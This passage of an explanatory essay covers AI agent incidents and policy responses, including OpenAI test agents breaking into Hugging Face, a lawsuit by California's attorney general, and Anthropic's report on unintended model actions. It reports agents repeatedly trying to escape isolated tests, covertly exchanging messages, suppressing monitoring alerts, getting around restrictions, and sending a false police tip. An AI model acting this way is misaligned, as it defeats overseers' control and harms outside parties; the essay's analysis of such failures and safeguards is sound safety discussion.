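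Older machines can also act without instructions. MCAS pushed planes into dives that no pilot had asked for, but it did not look for a way around the pilots. An AI agent may try one method after another until something works, which makes a small weakness much more dangerous. Suppose each attempt to escape from an isolated test has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. Someone who tries ten times will almost certainly fail. If 1,200 agents make 100 independent attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. METR found that agents that were supposed to be separate had been exchanging messages, so one agent's discovery could help the others.

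Teaching ChatGPT users to be careful could not have prevented the break-in, because no user was involved. Training OpenAI's staff might have helped them set up the test more securely or stop it sooner. Two and a half days is plenty of time for a trained person to respond once they know something is wrong. But people can't easily watch 700 agents unaided. Checking each one for a minute would take a supervisor almost 12 hours. Staff therefore need software that raises an alarm and that the agents can't switch off. In factories and workshops, people bypassed the safeguards, but according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

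Training could not have helped as much at Hugging Face. It might have led staff to protect credentials better or notice the intrusion earlier, but no course could have taught them about a flaw that nobody there had discovered.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. Fortune reported that in one case a model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and that the police did not hear from the company until about two months later.

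Better-trained staff could have shortened that delay, and might have noticed beforehand that a test could reach real websites. Anthropic went beyond training and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is closer to eliminating the hazard. In response to the break-in, OpenAI also isolated its tests more, tightened limits on internet access and increased monitoring.

User education has a larger role when customers run agents themselves. They can learn to keep backups and to give an agent access to one folder instead of the whole computer. They can also approve important actions, but only if the agent prompts them. If it does so hundreds of times a day, they will learn to click "yes" without reading, much as Therac-25 operators learned to press "P" to proceed past frequent error messages.

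### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety, and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights the whole community shares. He did not rely on product-liability law, which would fit poorly because OpenAI had not sold the agents to the victim.

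California courts have applied public-nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. That harm was already present in many houses, but much of the harm California fears from OpenAI's agents has not happened yet.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer the allegation in court. It may still be the most damaging claim in the suit, because outsiders can't judge whether a company's tests are safe without knowing how often they go wrong.

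California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and Anthropic's report supports that reply. But if every lab knows about the problem, OpenAI should have expected it, so the reply works better as an argument for industry-wide rules than as a defense.

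California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organizations it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. The case is only a few weeks old. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could matter more than either penalty.
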